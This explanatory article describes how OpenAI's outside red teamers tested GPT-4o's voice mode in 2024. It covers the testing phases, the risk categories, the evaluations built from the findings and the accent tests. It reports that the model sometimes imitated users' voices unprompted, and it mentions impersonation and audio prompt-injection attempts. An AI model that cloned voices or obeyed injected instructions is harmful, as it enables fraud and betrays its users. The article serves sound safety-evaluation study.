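# How OpenAI's external red teamers tested GPT-4o's voice mode before its 2024 release

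## What a speech-to-speech model is and why it needed new tests

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model can take in and produce text, images and sound, and can also take in video. OpenAI used the model's audio abilities to build Advanced Voice Mode, a ChatGPT feature for spoken conversations with the model. GPT-4o is called a speech-to-speech model because it takes in and produces audio itself, without separate programs for transcribing and reading aloud. Between early March and late June 2024, before any customer could use the feature, OpenAI gave more than 100 people from outside the company access to unfinished versions of GPT-4o and asked them to look for harmful or unexpected behaviour. This practice is called red teaming, after military exercises in which a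 "red team" plays the enemy.

OpenAI had already red-teamed GPT-4 and the version of GPT-4 that takes in images. The new element in GPT-4o was sound, and ChatGPT's earlier voice feature shows why that made such a difference.

### Three models in a row

The older Voice Mode used three models in sequence, according to *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing the new model. A simple model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model turned the reply into audio. Users waited an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

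Besides adding delay, the chain lost information, because the language model received only a transcript of the speech. According to OpenAI, the lost information included tone, the presence of several speakers, and background noise. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) add pacing to this list in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. The language model also could not laugh, sing or express emotion, because it could output only text.

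If a woman with a Glasgow accent, close to tears, asks in a crowded station when the next train leaves, GPT-4 receives only the text of her question. It would receive the same text if a bored teenager in Lagos asked, so it could not tell the two speakers apart.

This limitation had safety benefits. Everything that entered or left the language model was text, so a filter built for typed chat could also work for spoken chat. GPT-4 received a transcript instead of the audio, so it could not imitate a speaker's voice or guess their nationality from their accent.

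### One network for text and sound

In GPT-4o, a single neural network processes all inputs and outputs. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes it as an "autoregressive omni model". An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time, assigning each candidate for the next piece a probability based on everything that came before. In a text model the earlier pieces are fragments of words, but in a speech-to-speech model they can also be stretches of sound, so the user's voice, accent and background noise become part of what the model continues from. OpenAI does not disclose in the card how GPT-4o divides sound into pieces.

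The average response time fell to 320 milliseconds, with a minimum of 232, which OpenAI likens to the gap between speakers in human conversation. The new average was about one ninth of the average with GPT-3.5 and one seventeenth of the average with GPT-4. OpenAI reported these response times without giving the conditions under which it measured them. The conversation still ran in turns. Uberti and Malkani explain that a small separate program, the turn detector, had to determine that the user had finished before the large model could start.

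The need to reply quickly limits what a safeguard can do. A filter that held back each spoken reply until it was complete would bring back the old delay, so at least one of OpenAI's checks, the one on the model's voice, runs while the model is speaking.

### What the sound carries, and what can go wrong with it

Once a speaker's voice is in the input, the model can produce more speech in that voice. Without safeguards, a fraudster with a short clip of someone else could generate speech that the person never spoke. OpenAI names impersonation and the spread of false information as the harms of this ability. During testing, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

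A voice also identifies the speaker. OpenAI treats this as a privacy and surveillance risk, especially for private individuals and for obscure recordings of public figures. Typed tests cannot measure this risk because they contain no voice to recognise. If a tester types "Who is speaking?" and the model correctly answers that it cannot tell, the tester still does not know what the model would do with a recording.

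A speaker's accent raises related problems. The model may guess where the speaker comes from, which the audio could plausibly support. OpenAI calls this sensitive trait attribution. It may also guess at intelligence, religion or criminal history, which no recording of a voice can establish, and OpenAI calls that ungrounded inference. The model may also serve some accents worse than others. The older chain presumably had this problem too, since transcription programs make mistakes, but the mistakes would have been visible in the transcript. GPT-4o's answer does not pass through a transcript, so a tester has to keep the words fixed, vary the voice and compare the results.

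The model can respond to a user's apparent mood and speak with feeling itself. Red teamers got it to repeat false claims and produce conspiracy theories, a known weakness of text models, and some worried that such material would persuade more people when spoken with emphasis. OpenAI's survey experiments did not support this worry, and the company rated the persuasion risk of the voice as low and that of the text as marginally medium. However, those experiments measured shifts in political preference, which is a narrower matter than belief in a conspiracy theory.

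Background sound is the least explored of these risks. OpenAI reports "anecdotal" evidence that the model's safe behaviour became less reliable with background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions while it was speaking, but gives no rate. The model may also generate sounds other than speech, such as a scream, a gunshot or music, and a transcript would show little or nothing of them.

Much of the older testing still applies. If a user asks aloud for instructions to commit a crime, the harm is in the words of the answer, so testers can judge it from a transcript. OpenAI found that the refusals it had trained into the model for text largely carried over to speech. New tests were necessary for harms that come from the sound of the answer, and for cases where the way a question sounds changes how the model responds.

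### Where the model's voice comes from

The last model in the chain only converted text replies into audio. GPT-4o has no separate component for this, and OpenAI had to train it to use the intended voice.

The method relies on the system message, which the developer places at the start of a conversation, before any user input. In a text chatbot it holds written instructions. For GPT-4o's speech it also holds a voice sample. OpenAI taught the model to use this sample during post-training, the stage at which a developer trains a model on examples of wanted behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data. In all of its post-training audio, OpenAI used the voice in the system message as the base voice for the ideal reply. A training example would therefore consist roughly of a sample of one voice, a user's question in another voice, and a target answer in the sample's voice. From many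 such examples, the model learns to continue in the sample's voice. In the product, OpenAI permits only a few preset voices, which it created with voice actors.

This arrangement helps explain why there was a risk that the model would imitate users. During a conversation, the model's input contains at least two voices, the sample's and the user's, and only training makes it more likely to use the sample's. OpenAI could not remove the underlying ability, because Advanced Voice Mode needs it to speak. In the system card, OpenAI counts the mode's ordinary operation as a use of voice generation, the same capability that would let a fraudster clone a stranger's voice from a clip.

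### Terms for reading the results

Red teamers tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at particular stages of its training. A fault found in a March checkpoint may have been gone by June, and new ones may have appeared.

OpenAI uses post-training to build safeguards into the model and places other safeguards around it. Much of post-training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Too much of this training causes over-refusal, where the model turns down something harmless. The safeguards around the model are classifiers, separate programs that sort their input into categories such as "the selected voice" and "some other voice". An output classifier checks what the model produces and can cut it off.

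Two numbers describe how well a classifier raises alarms. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that set off an alarm:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed cases)

In a made-up example, the model switches to a wrong voice in 20 of 1,000 conversations. The classifier raises 25 alarms, and 18 of them are correct. Its precision is 18/25, or 0.72, and its recall is 18/20, or 0.90. The seven false alarms end conversations unnecessarily, and the classifier misses two wrong voices.

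Precision also depends on how common the fault is. If the model drifted in only 2 conversations out of 1,000, the same classifier would catch about 2 and still raise about 7 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 0.2. Anyone who quotes a precision figure from a test set needs to know what share of that set were real cases.

### The system card and its versions

Most of what the public knows about this testing comes from the system card, which OpenAI dated 8 August 2024 and published as a web page and a PDF. In October 2024, OpenAI also posted it to arXiv, a public repository of research papers. The PDF and the arXiv paper describe the voice tests the same way, but the web page differs in several places.

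OpenAI's web page and arXiv paper give different figures for a headline result, the model's safety on prompts that seek disallowed content. On the web page, OpenAI reports that 0.99 of the model's text answers and 1.0 of its spoken answers were not unsafe. The paper's main table gives 0.95 for text and 0.93 for speech. Speech therefore looks slightly safer than text on the web page, with almost no failures, but slightly less safe in the paper's table, where 7 in 100 spoken answers fail. The paper's appendix still gives 0.99 and 1.0. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy in either version, and until it does, the lower pair is the more prudent one to rely on.

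Other differences are smaller:

- The paper includes a sentence, missing from the web page, that lets the model name a speaker when the content of the recording explicitly identifies that person.
- The web page has footnotes that the paper lacks, among them a warning that the safeguards against erotic and violent speech were not designed for nonverbal sounds.
- METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, ran 86 tasks according to the paper and 77 according to the web page.
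- In the paper OpenAI describes its measures as intended "to ensure the model is safe and aligned". On the web page the aim is "to enhance safety and alignment", which is a weaker claim.

Both versions also contain plain errors. For example, the text reports an improvement with GPT-4o from 6.1% to 71.4% on a set of school science questions in Hausa, but the accompanying table lists those scores for Amharic.

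A larger reservation is that OpenAI designed and ran the voice tests on its own product and chose what to publish. The card includes assessments by two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, but they examined the model's capacity for autonomous action and scheming, and OpenAI notes that such third-party work focused on text and vision.

### GPT-4o and its voice mode by late 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model choices on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it through the company's API. Advanced Voice Mode remained the default way of talking to ChatGPT until its successor, GPT-Live, began to roll out on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), which announced the rollout, describes a family of voice models that take in and produce speech at the same time and pass harder questions to a separate text model. Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-Live was replacing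 Advanced Voice Mode, but OpenAI kept the older voice modes available for people who wanted video or screen sharing, which GPT-Live could not yet handle. Like Advanced Voice Mode, GPT-Live speaks only in predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating real people.

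## Choosing the testers and staging their access

### Who the testers were

According to OpenAI, the outside testers together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Their self-reported expertise covered 26 fields, including law, child safety, biometrics, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). OpenAI thanks 97 red teamers by name in the PDF's acknowledgments, but the total was above 100, so at least a few are unnamed. The acknowledgments also list three red-teaming organisations: METR and Apollo Research, whose assessments concerned text rather than voice, and Virtue AI, an AI security company whose role OpenAI does not describe.

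OpenAI had already published the same list of 26 fields, in the same order, in a 2023 open call for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts whom it could ask to test one system after another. Many of the GPT-4o testers probably came from this pool, though OpenAI does not say so in the system card. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant subject but not experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people who spoke more than one language, and it gave priority to variety of subject and region. Members could agree to as little as five hours of work a year, and OpenAI chose which of them to invite to each project.

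OpenAI's 2023 list of fields was an imperfect guide to the expertise needed to test a speaking model. It included biometrics as well as languages and linguistics, but not phonetics, acoustics or speech technology. The list was described by OpenAI as open-ended, and some testers may have had such knowledge under another heading. Still, an acoustics specialist might have systematically tested background noise and poor recordings, for which OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence in the end.

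*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper published three months after the system card, explains how the company usually picks its testers. OpenAI's staff first work out who might cause which harm to whom, a step called threat modelling. They draw on early test results, past trouble with the company's content rules and the uses they expect. They then decide which experts to invite based on the likely harms. For GPT-4, the company gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, its image generator, it put more weight on misinformation and biased depictions. The white paper does not give the equivalent reasoning for GPT-4o, although OpenAI credits three of the paper's four authors with work on that model's safety.

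They add that the right mix of testers may also depend on age, gender and education. Age and gender matter more for a voice model than for a text model, because they change how a person sounds. OpenAI has published the testers' languages, countries and fields but not their ages or genders, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tried the model with, for example, an elderly person's voice. The testers could speak 45 languages between them, but OpenAI does not say how many of those they used to test the model or how many people covered each one.

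### Four phases of access

OpenAI widened the testers' access in four phases but does not give separate dates for them. In the table, a "candidate" is a version the company was considering for release.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Input | Output | Conversation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single-turn | Internal tool |
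| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single-turn and multi-turn | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and candidates with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multi-turn | Internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multi-turn, in real time | Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app |

The phases add up to 170 places, but OpenAI gives the total number of testers only as "more than 100", and the acknowledgments list 97 names, so some people almost certainly took part more than once. If the same 65 people worked in phases 3 and 4 and nobody else returned, the total would be 105. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and other arrangements also fit the figures. The overlap matters because returning testers can notice what has changed since the last version, and newcomers may try something the others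 never thought of.

In phase 1, each conversation consisted of one message and one reply. That is enough to find out what a model can do with a voice, such as whether it will guess where a speaker comes from. Testing this early also shows how the model behaves before most of the safeguards exist. Ahmad and colleagues see this as the main benefit of early access, since the results can shape the first rounds of post-training. But they note that unfinished models are harder to use and less helpful, so a tester may underestimate what the final version can do.

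Phase 2 introduced the first safeguards, which testers could then attack. Conversations could now run to several turns, so a tester could rephrase a request the model had refused and try again. Each turn also added more of the user's speech to the model's input, and testers could look for faults that a single reply can't show, such as a change of voice halfway through a conversation. They could also show the model a photograph and ask about it aloud. A safeguard that worked on a purely spoken request might fail when half of the request was in the picture.

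The number of testers more than doubled in phase 3, so OpenAI could try its improved safeguards on a wider range of voices and languages. OpenAI says on its web page that multilingual examples from the red teamers exposed uneven performance in the classifier that checks the model's voice. The phase 3 model could also produce images, which the version of Advanced Voice Mode that testers used on their phones in phase 4 could not.

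Phase 4 is the only phase in which OpenAI describes the conversations as taking place in real time. The testers talked to the model through the app, as customers would, and compared the final candidates, although review and tagging still took place in the internal tool. In live speech, people interrupt, cough, trail off or talk in a moving car. OpenAI links some cases in which the model imitated a user's voice to short, often inaudible messages that come from a cough or a noisy background. A tester who prepares a complete message and submits it through a tool will seldom produce messages like these.

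The most realistic test therefore came last, when OpenAI had the least time left to change the model. This order is understandable, since a company cannot test a finished app before it has one. But testers had only one phase to find faults that appear only in live conversation, compared with four for faults in the model's basic abilities. Even phase 4 differed from ordinary use. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a pre-release version may lack the monitoring and enforcement applied to a released product. Testing after release removes this difference, but by then users are already exposed to any faults the testers find.

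The size of the campaign also limited what it could find. OpenAI does not report how many conversations the testers held, so the following numbers are invented. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of the 170 tester places produced 50 conversations, there would be 8,500 in all. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would almost certainly appear. One that occurs once in 10,000 would happen every day in a product with millions of users, but would have a 57% chance of appearing in testing. If that fault existed only in the phase 4 version, whose 65 testers would have produced 3,250 conversations, the chance would fall to 28%.

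Red teamers are more likely than this calculation suggests to find faults that a deliberate attack can trigger, because they look for them. The calculation is more realistic for accidents that nobody is trying to cause. More testers would help, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this form of testing takes a lot of time and money. They recommend using the results to build automated tests that staff can repeat cheaply, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o.

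### What the testers looked for and reported

OpenAI asked the testers to explore the model's abilities, assess new kinds of risk and attack the safeguards as they developed, with particular attention to whatever audio had introduced. The company lists 13 categories that they covered:

- disallowed content, such as illegal erotic material, violence and self-harm
- misinformation and disinformation
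- bias
- ungrounded inferences about a speaker
- sensitive trait attribution
- private information
- geolocation, or working out where someone is
- identifying people
- the model's reading of emotions, and users' tendency to treat it as human
- fraud and impersonation
- copyright
- abilities in the natural sciences
- observations about different languages

OpenAI does not say how many people worked on each category or how much time they spent on it.

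OpenAI's instructions to red teamers depend on the campaign's purpose, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The company often lets testers explore freely when it wants to discover unknown risks, but when it wants to examine a known risk, it may specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for reporting results. The instructions for GPT-4o combined both aims.

The choice of interface has a similar effect. Direct access through an API lets a tester run many prompts automatically, and a consumer app shows how people will use the model. A specialised tool can display several of the model's answers side by side, with set questions about each. It yields well-organised data, but Ahmad and colleagues note that it can also steer testers towards particular tasks, whereas an interface like ChatGPT's encourages exploration. GPT-4o's testers used an internal tool for three phases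 before they moved to the app. OpenAI has not described the tool's design.

For each finding, a tester usually records the prompt and response, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. Spoken exchanges are harder to capture in this format than typed ones, because the evidence may lie in a pause, a tone or a change of voice. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that documentation methods will have to develop as conversations get longer and involve more than text.

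OpenAI reports that the testers found the model sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent. A transcript would not show this, and a listener has to know how the language normally sounds to notice it. This is a good reason to recruit testers by language as well as by profession.

Other findings had little to do with voice. Several testers were scientists, and one judged that GPT-4o could follow research-level quantum physics well enough to help with brainstorming. Testers also got the model to work with specialised scientific software and unusual data formats, but it often made mistakes with complicated figures. Judgements like these require a tester who knows the subject better than the model does, and Ahmad and colleagues expect such people to become harder to find as models improve.

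During early testing by red teamers and OpenAI staff, some users spoke to the model as though they had formed a bond with it ("This is our last day together"). OpenAI thought this seemed harmless but was worth studying over longer periods. A separate persuasion survey covered more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted stated party preferences 78% as much as clips by humans, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with humans. According to the raw figures on OpenAI's web page, a conversation with the model shifted opinion by 5.74% at first and 0.82% a week later, compared with 8.85% and 1.78% for a conversation with a human.

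Accounts from the testers' side are scarce. One is *OpenAI*, a case study on the website of the security company ControlPlane, which employs Torin van den Bulk, a named red teamer who also tested three later OpenAI systems. The case study lists impersonation attempts and prompt injection by audio among his work on GPT-4o. Prompt injection means placing instructions in the material a model processes, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. With a speech-to-speech model, an attacker could in principle put the instructions in a recording. OpenAI reports no measurement of this risk in the system card, so the case study adds to the public record, although it does not describe any individual attack or give a success rate.

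Its claims about the results deserve more caution. ControlPlane says early injection and impersonation attacks led to both the preset voices and the classifier that enforces them. Ahmad and colleagues support part of this. They write that red-teaming data informed the safeguards against deviations from the preset voice, but they do not mention injection in that connection. The case study's performance figures repeat those in the system card, so they are not independent results. The page is also an advertisement, and ends by inviting readers to ask about the firm's services. One risk of red teaming that Ahmad and colleagues identify is that people who see a system early may gain this kind of advantage, a head start in research or business.

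### Independence and confidentiality

OpenAI chose the testers, the versions they saw, and what to publish. It also paid at least the testers who belonged to the network. According to OpenAI's 2023 call, members work under non-disclosure agreements, and projects may stay confidential indefinitely. Membership does not stop them from publishing their other research. But a tester who thought that OpenAI had underestimated a risk would have struggled to make the case publicly, because the agreement would probably cover the evidence.

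Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one of the four purposes of external red teaming, and argue that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. That is true compared with testing by employees alone. A linguistics professor does not depend on OpenAI for a career, and can try things that would not occur to the people who built the model. However, this independence covers only how the testers probe the model, not what happens to their findings.

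The company has reasons for keeping control. Its staff are the first to see a new model's abilities, so they are best placed to set the initial priorities. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a summary for general readers, adds that outside testers can later refine or expand them. Paying testers is also justified, since unpaid work would fall to those who could afford to do it for nothing. Ahmad and colleagues warn that imagining attacks and handling harmful material can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and they recommend fair pay, mental health support and informed consent. Voice may make this harm worse, since OpenAI believes that erotic or violent speech can affect people more strongly than the same words in writing.

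Secrecy is easiest to defend before release. If a tester published a way to make the model clone voices, other people could use it until OpenAI fixed the problem. This reason mostly no longer applies after the fix, so it cannot justify confidentiality without an end date. Trade secrets may need protection for longer, but that protection serves the company, not the people its product might harm.

OpenAI also decides what counts as a failure. After a campaign, its staff compare the testers' examples with the company's policies. If no policy applies, they consider whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable. For GPT-4o, outsiders can see the resulting policies but have no list of the complaints that OpenAI decided not to act on.

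OpenAI published a substantial amount about the testing. It disclosed the four phases, the categories, the testers' fields and several failures. One of these, which it could have kept to itself, was the model's imitation of users' voices, and the web page includes a recording of it. But OpenAI had a safeguard to present for that failure. It gave only a general description of problems whose remedies were still immature, such as background noise and interruptions. It published no count of findings and no breakdown by severity, although its testers usually rate the risk of each finding and the figures would presumably be easy to compile. Those figures would help readers judge the campaign without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack.

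The system card names testers but states that their participation is not an endorsement of OpenAI's deployment plans or policies. In its 2023 call, OpenAI described the network as a complement to outside governance such as third-party audits, which implies that the network is not itself an audit. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming also needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI's summary of their white paper omits that recommendation and three of the six limitations the paper lists: the cost, the possible harm to testers and the commercial head start testers may gain.

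METR's work on the same model is an example of a more independent arrangement. METR published its own full report on GPT-4o's ability to carry out tasks, and OpenAI links to it from the system card, so readers can compare the company's summary with METR's account. The card has no link to a comparable outside report on voice mode.

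## Turning the testers' findings into repeatable measurements

A red teamer's finding comes from one conversation with one version of the model. The model may answer the same question differently next time, and the next checkpoint may behave differently too. OpenAI therefore needed tests it could repeat on every checkpoint to measure how common a fault was and whether further training had reduced it. It built some of these tests from the red teamers' findings and adapted others from tests written for text models, using a synthetic voice to read them to GPT-4o.

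### From one conversation to a test

Suppose a tester plays the model a recording and asks how intelligent the speaker is, and the model gives an opinion. OpenAI's staff first have to define what the model should have done. They draw on the company's usage policies, its moderation tool and the Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, according to Ahmad and colleagues. OpenAI decided that the model should refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence but should answer questions about accent in cautious terms, such as "they sound like they have a British accent".

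Some findings did not fall under any content policy. For example, when the model imitated a tester's voice, the tester had not asked for anything forbidden, and Ahmad and colleagues treat the fault partly as a matter of user experience. OpenAI could still test for it, because a test needs only a definition of the wanted behaviour, which here was to keep to the preset voice.

The next step is to gather more cases, starting from the testers' prompts. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from those the red teamers had written. For GPT-4o, OpenAI says it sometimes used the testers' insights for "targeted synthetic data generation", but it does not say which tests contain such data. A good set of cases also includes requests that the model should fulfil, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks.

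OpenAI then graded the answers using human labellers and autograders, which are programs that apply a fixed criterion, such as whether the model refused. The company says on its web page that it used both, but in the PDF it says "and / or", so people may not have checked every test. An autograder can be another language model or a simple list of rules. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an independent set of tests for voice assistants, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase like "Sorry, I cannot". This method is quick, but it miscounts answers in which the model apologises and then complies.

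False alarms distort the results most when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, an autograder that wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones adds about 20 false failures. OpenAI does not report how often its autograders agreed with human labellers on the voice tests, so differences of a point or two in its safety scores are hard to interpret.

Finally, OpenAI runs the same cases on an early checkpoint, GPT-4o-early, and on the version it released, GPT-4o-deployed. On questions about speakers' traits, for example, the share of correct responses rose from 0.60 to 0.84. Because both models got the same cases, easier questions can't explain the rise. But the rise would overstate the progress if OpenAI had trained the model on very similar examples, and the company does not say whether it kept its training and test material separate.

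OpenAI also reused the testers' recordings to check whether its safeguards, including the classifier for the model's voice, worked across many voices. Such recordings capture real hesitations, room acoustics and microphone effects. They are harder to reuse when a conversation has several turns, because the tester's second message responds to what the old checkpoint said and may not make sense after a new checkpoint's reply.

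### Reading written tests aloud

The testers' material covered only what they had thought to try. Researchers had already written large collections of questions with known answers for text models, and OpenAI wanted to use these for speech too. It converted them to spoken audio with text-to-speech (TTS) software, mainly its own Voice Engine, which can imitate a voice from a short sample.

OpenAI's example of a suitable question is how much more light a telescope with a 50 cm opening gathers than an eye with a 5 mm pupil. Voice Engine reads the question aloud, GPT-4o receives the audio and replies in speech, and the grader checks only the words of the reply. The correct answer is 10,000 times, because the opening is 100 times as wide as the pupil and so has 100² times the area. The question still works as audio because it consists of ordinary words and two measurements that are easy to say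 aloud.

The unsuitable question defines two operations on polynomials. *T* multiplies a polynomial *p* by *x*, and *S* takes its derivative, *p*′. The question is which of several statements about them is true. On paper, the calculation is short:

*S*(*T*(*p*)) = (*xp*)′ = *p* + *xp*′

*T*(*S*(*p*)) = *xp*′

Applying the two operations in different orders gives results that differ by exactly *p*. A listener has to distinguish *ST* from *TS*, and *p* from *p*′, by ear. The written question also uses arrows and nested brackets, which people read aloud in different ways. If the synthetic voice skips the mark in *p*′, the definition of *S* becomes contradictory.

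OpenAI either left such questions out or rewrote them first, arguing that people were unlikely to dictate such material in Advanced Voice Mode. That is probably true of most users, but a student might well read out a homework problem, and the converted tests provide little evidence of how the model would handle one.

Chen and colleagues used a similar conversion, with Google's TTS software, for most of their tests. The audio version of GPT-4o scored 86.42 out of 100 overall, about three points below the 89.49 that GPT-4o scored when it received the questions as text. When a separate program transcribed the speech for it, GPT-4o scored 87.23. This suggests that GPT-4o kept most of its ability when the spoken questions were clear and suitable for speech.

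### What the conversion can hide

OpenAI warns that a wrong answer in these tests may be caused by the synthetic voice rather than the model. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. The researchers gave exam questions to a text-to-speech program without rewriting them first. The program skipped the blank in a fill-in-the-blank question, leaving an unfinished sentence with no sign of what was missing. It turned a formula for adding up the connections in a network into a statement that the total "is v". The researchers then had a language model rewrite the questions for speech and used two transcription programs to look for errors in the new audio. Human listeners checked a sample of the clips with at least one mismatch and judged 6% to 8% of the sample seriously wrong. OpenAI published no comparable error rate for Voice Engine.

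Errors in the synthetic speech usually make a model look worse than it is, because it answers a different question from the one intended. In a safety test, they can make the model look safer than it is, because if the voice garbles a request for something dangerous, the model may give a harmless answer, which the grader counts as a success.

Synthetic speech may also differ from the speech of real users. OpenAI says its converted tests may not capture intonation, emotional tone, background noise or people talking over each other. Chen and colleagues compared six other voice systems on real and synthetic recordings of the same kind of everyday questions. All six scored higher on the synthetic recordings, by 0.03 to 1.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The real speakers had used their own devices, so their recordings were noisier.

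Emotion is especially hard to synthesise. In *MultiVox* (2025), ten listeners rated how well speech conveyed an intended vocal quality and how natural it sounded. Professional voice actors scored 4.6 and 4.5 respectively, while the better of two text-to-speech systems scored 3.1 and 3.3. Neither system was Voice Engine, which may perform better. Still, a test that depends on the model noticing a user's fear or anger needs speech that conveys it convincingly.

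Written questions also lack the slips people make when they talk. Chen and colleagues added such slips to written questions and converted the questions to audio. Across six systems, repeated words and pauses lowered the average score by about 10%, and mispronunciations lowered it by 20%. Grammatical errors lowered it by less than 3%, perhaps because language models' training text contains many of them. The comparison did not include GPT-4o's audio version, so the size of the effect on it is unknown.

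Another problem is that grading only the words of the reply ignores how it sounds. The model could give the right answer about the telescope in the user's own voice, in a mocking tone or with a scream in the background, and still get full marks. OpenAI acknowledges that transcripts leave out sound effects, background noise and changes of voice. It uses separate classifiers to detect some unwanted audio, but describes no equivalent check for tone. Chen and colleagues also graded only text, partly because some of their systems could not speak, and left the evaluation of spoken replies to future work.

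### The accent test

OpenAI had good reason to test accents, because earlier speech technology had served some groups much worse than others. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) describes an audit in which five commercial transcription programs had error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. OpenAI tried to prevent such gaps in GPT-4o by using a diverse set of voices in post-training.

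To check the result, OpenAI had Voice Engine read the same kinds of task in two groups of voices. One group was 3 of OpenAI's official system voices, and the other was 27 English voice samples from men and women from many countries. GPT-4o always replied in the same preset voice, Shimmer, so only the user's voice varied.

The test of ability used four existing collections:

- TriviaQA, which consists of general knowledge questions
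- 12 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions
- HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text
- LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage

The MMLU subjects ranged from anatomy and virology to world religions. OpenAI left out subjects with a lot of mathematical or scientific notation and used a fixed random sample of the questions. It warns against comparing the scores with published results on the full collections.

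On all four tasks, GPT-4o performed "marginally but not significantly worse" with the 27 diverse voices than with the system voices. To test safety, OpenAI used an internal set of conversations to check whether the model followed its rules and refused requests consistently. It found no difference between voices.

These results make a large average gap unlikely, at least for speech of the kind Voice Engine produces. They are weaker evidence against a small gap, because "not significantly" depends on the number of questions, which OpenAI does not give. Suppose the model answered 500 separate questions in each group and got about 80% right. The difference would have to reach roughly

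1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points, to count as significant by the usual standard. A real gap of three points would often go undetected. Asking the same questions in both groups would make the test more sensitive. It is also notable that all four results leaned the same way. If accents made no difference and the tasks were independent, that would happen by chance one time in eight. The tasks shared the same voices, though, so they were not fully independent.

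Averaging is a more serious problem. If the model did 20 points worse with one of the 27 voices and equally well with the rest, the group's average would fall by only 0.7 points. OpenAI published a comparison of the two groups but no score for each accent, so a user from Manila or Glasgow cannot tell from the result how well the model will understand them. OpenAI also did not publish results by age or by dialect within a country, although the audit of commercial transcription had found its gap between groups of speakers in the same country.

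OpenAI tested GPT-4o with Voice Engine's imitations of the 27 voices it calls "human". If an imitation softened the speaker's accent, it made the test easier. Chen and colleagues found signs of this problem with other text-to-speech software. Voice assistants did noticeably worse with Indian and Philippine English than with American, British or Australian English, and the losses were larger for real recordings than for synthetic accents. The researchers suggest that synthetic accents drift towards standard English. However, the comparison is imperfect because the real and synthetic recordings contained different questions and covered different sets of accents. The researchers also report the pattern for voice assistants in general and give no separate accent gap for GPT-4o. Its overall score includes only American speakers in the part of the test that varied accents.

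OpenAI collected the 27 samples in "two data campaigns", and Ahmad and colleagues write that the red teamers' range of voices and accents helped create tests of this kind. Neither source states whether any of the same people also appeared in the post-training data, so it is unclear how new the voices were to the model. OpenAI also gives no result for an early checkpoint, so the test cannot show whether training on diverse voices made a difference.

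Shamsaie and Modarressi's later audit is an example of a more detailed test. They had a TTS program read 120 texts in 24 voices, which combined two genders, three age groups and four accents, and in ten styles from cheerful to whispered. For systems whose inner workings they could not inspect, they asked a question about each text and compared accuracy between groups. They then shuffled whole voices between the groups many times to see how often a gap of the same size would arise by chance. In a simulation, this method clearly detected a true gap of nine points. They report that two closed commercial models were sensitive to the speaker's voice. Their audit also relied on synthetic accents, but they name the groups they compared.

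### Languages other than English

All 27 voices spoke English. In a footnote that appears on its web page but not in the PDF, OpenAI says that future tests should also cover other languages with varying accents. The accent test therefore did not measure how the model responds to a Chilean speaking Spanish or a Moroccan speaking Arabic, or whether it refuses harmful requests as reliably in those languages as in English.

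A voice model's accuracy may depend more on the language spoken than on the accent. Wei and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on spoken exam questions in three languages. Its accuracy was between 80% and 82% in English across American, British and Indian accents, but between 63% and 67% in Chinese and between 61% and 64% in Korean. A test that varied only the English accents would not have shown this difference. Part of the difference may come from the model's weaker knowledge in Chinese and Korean or from poorer synthetic speech, and the result may not carry over to GPT-4o.

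In OpenAI's typed tests, GPT-4o answered 94.8% of a set of school science questions correctly in English and 65.8% in Yoruba. OpenAI did not publish a spoken version of this test, although it had a method for making one. Speech could widen the gap, since the model must also recognise the words.

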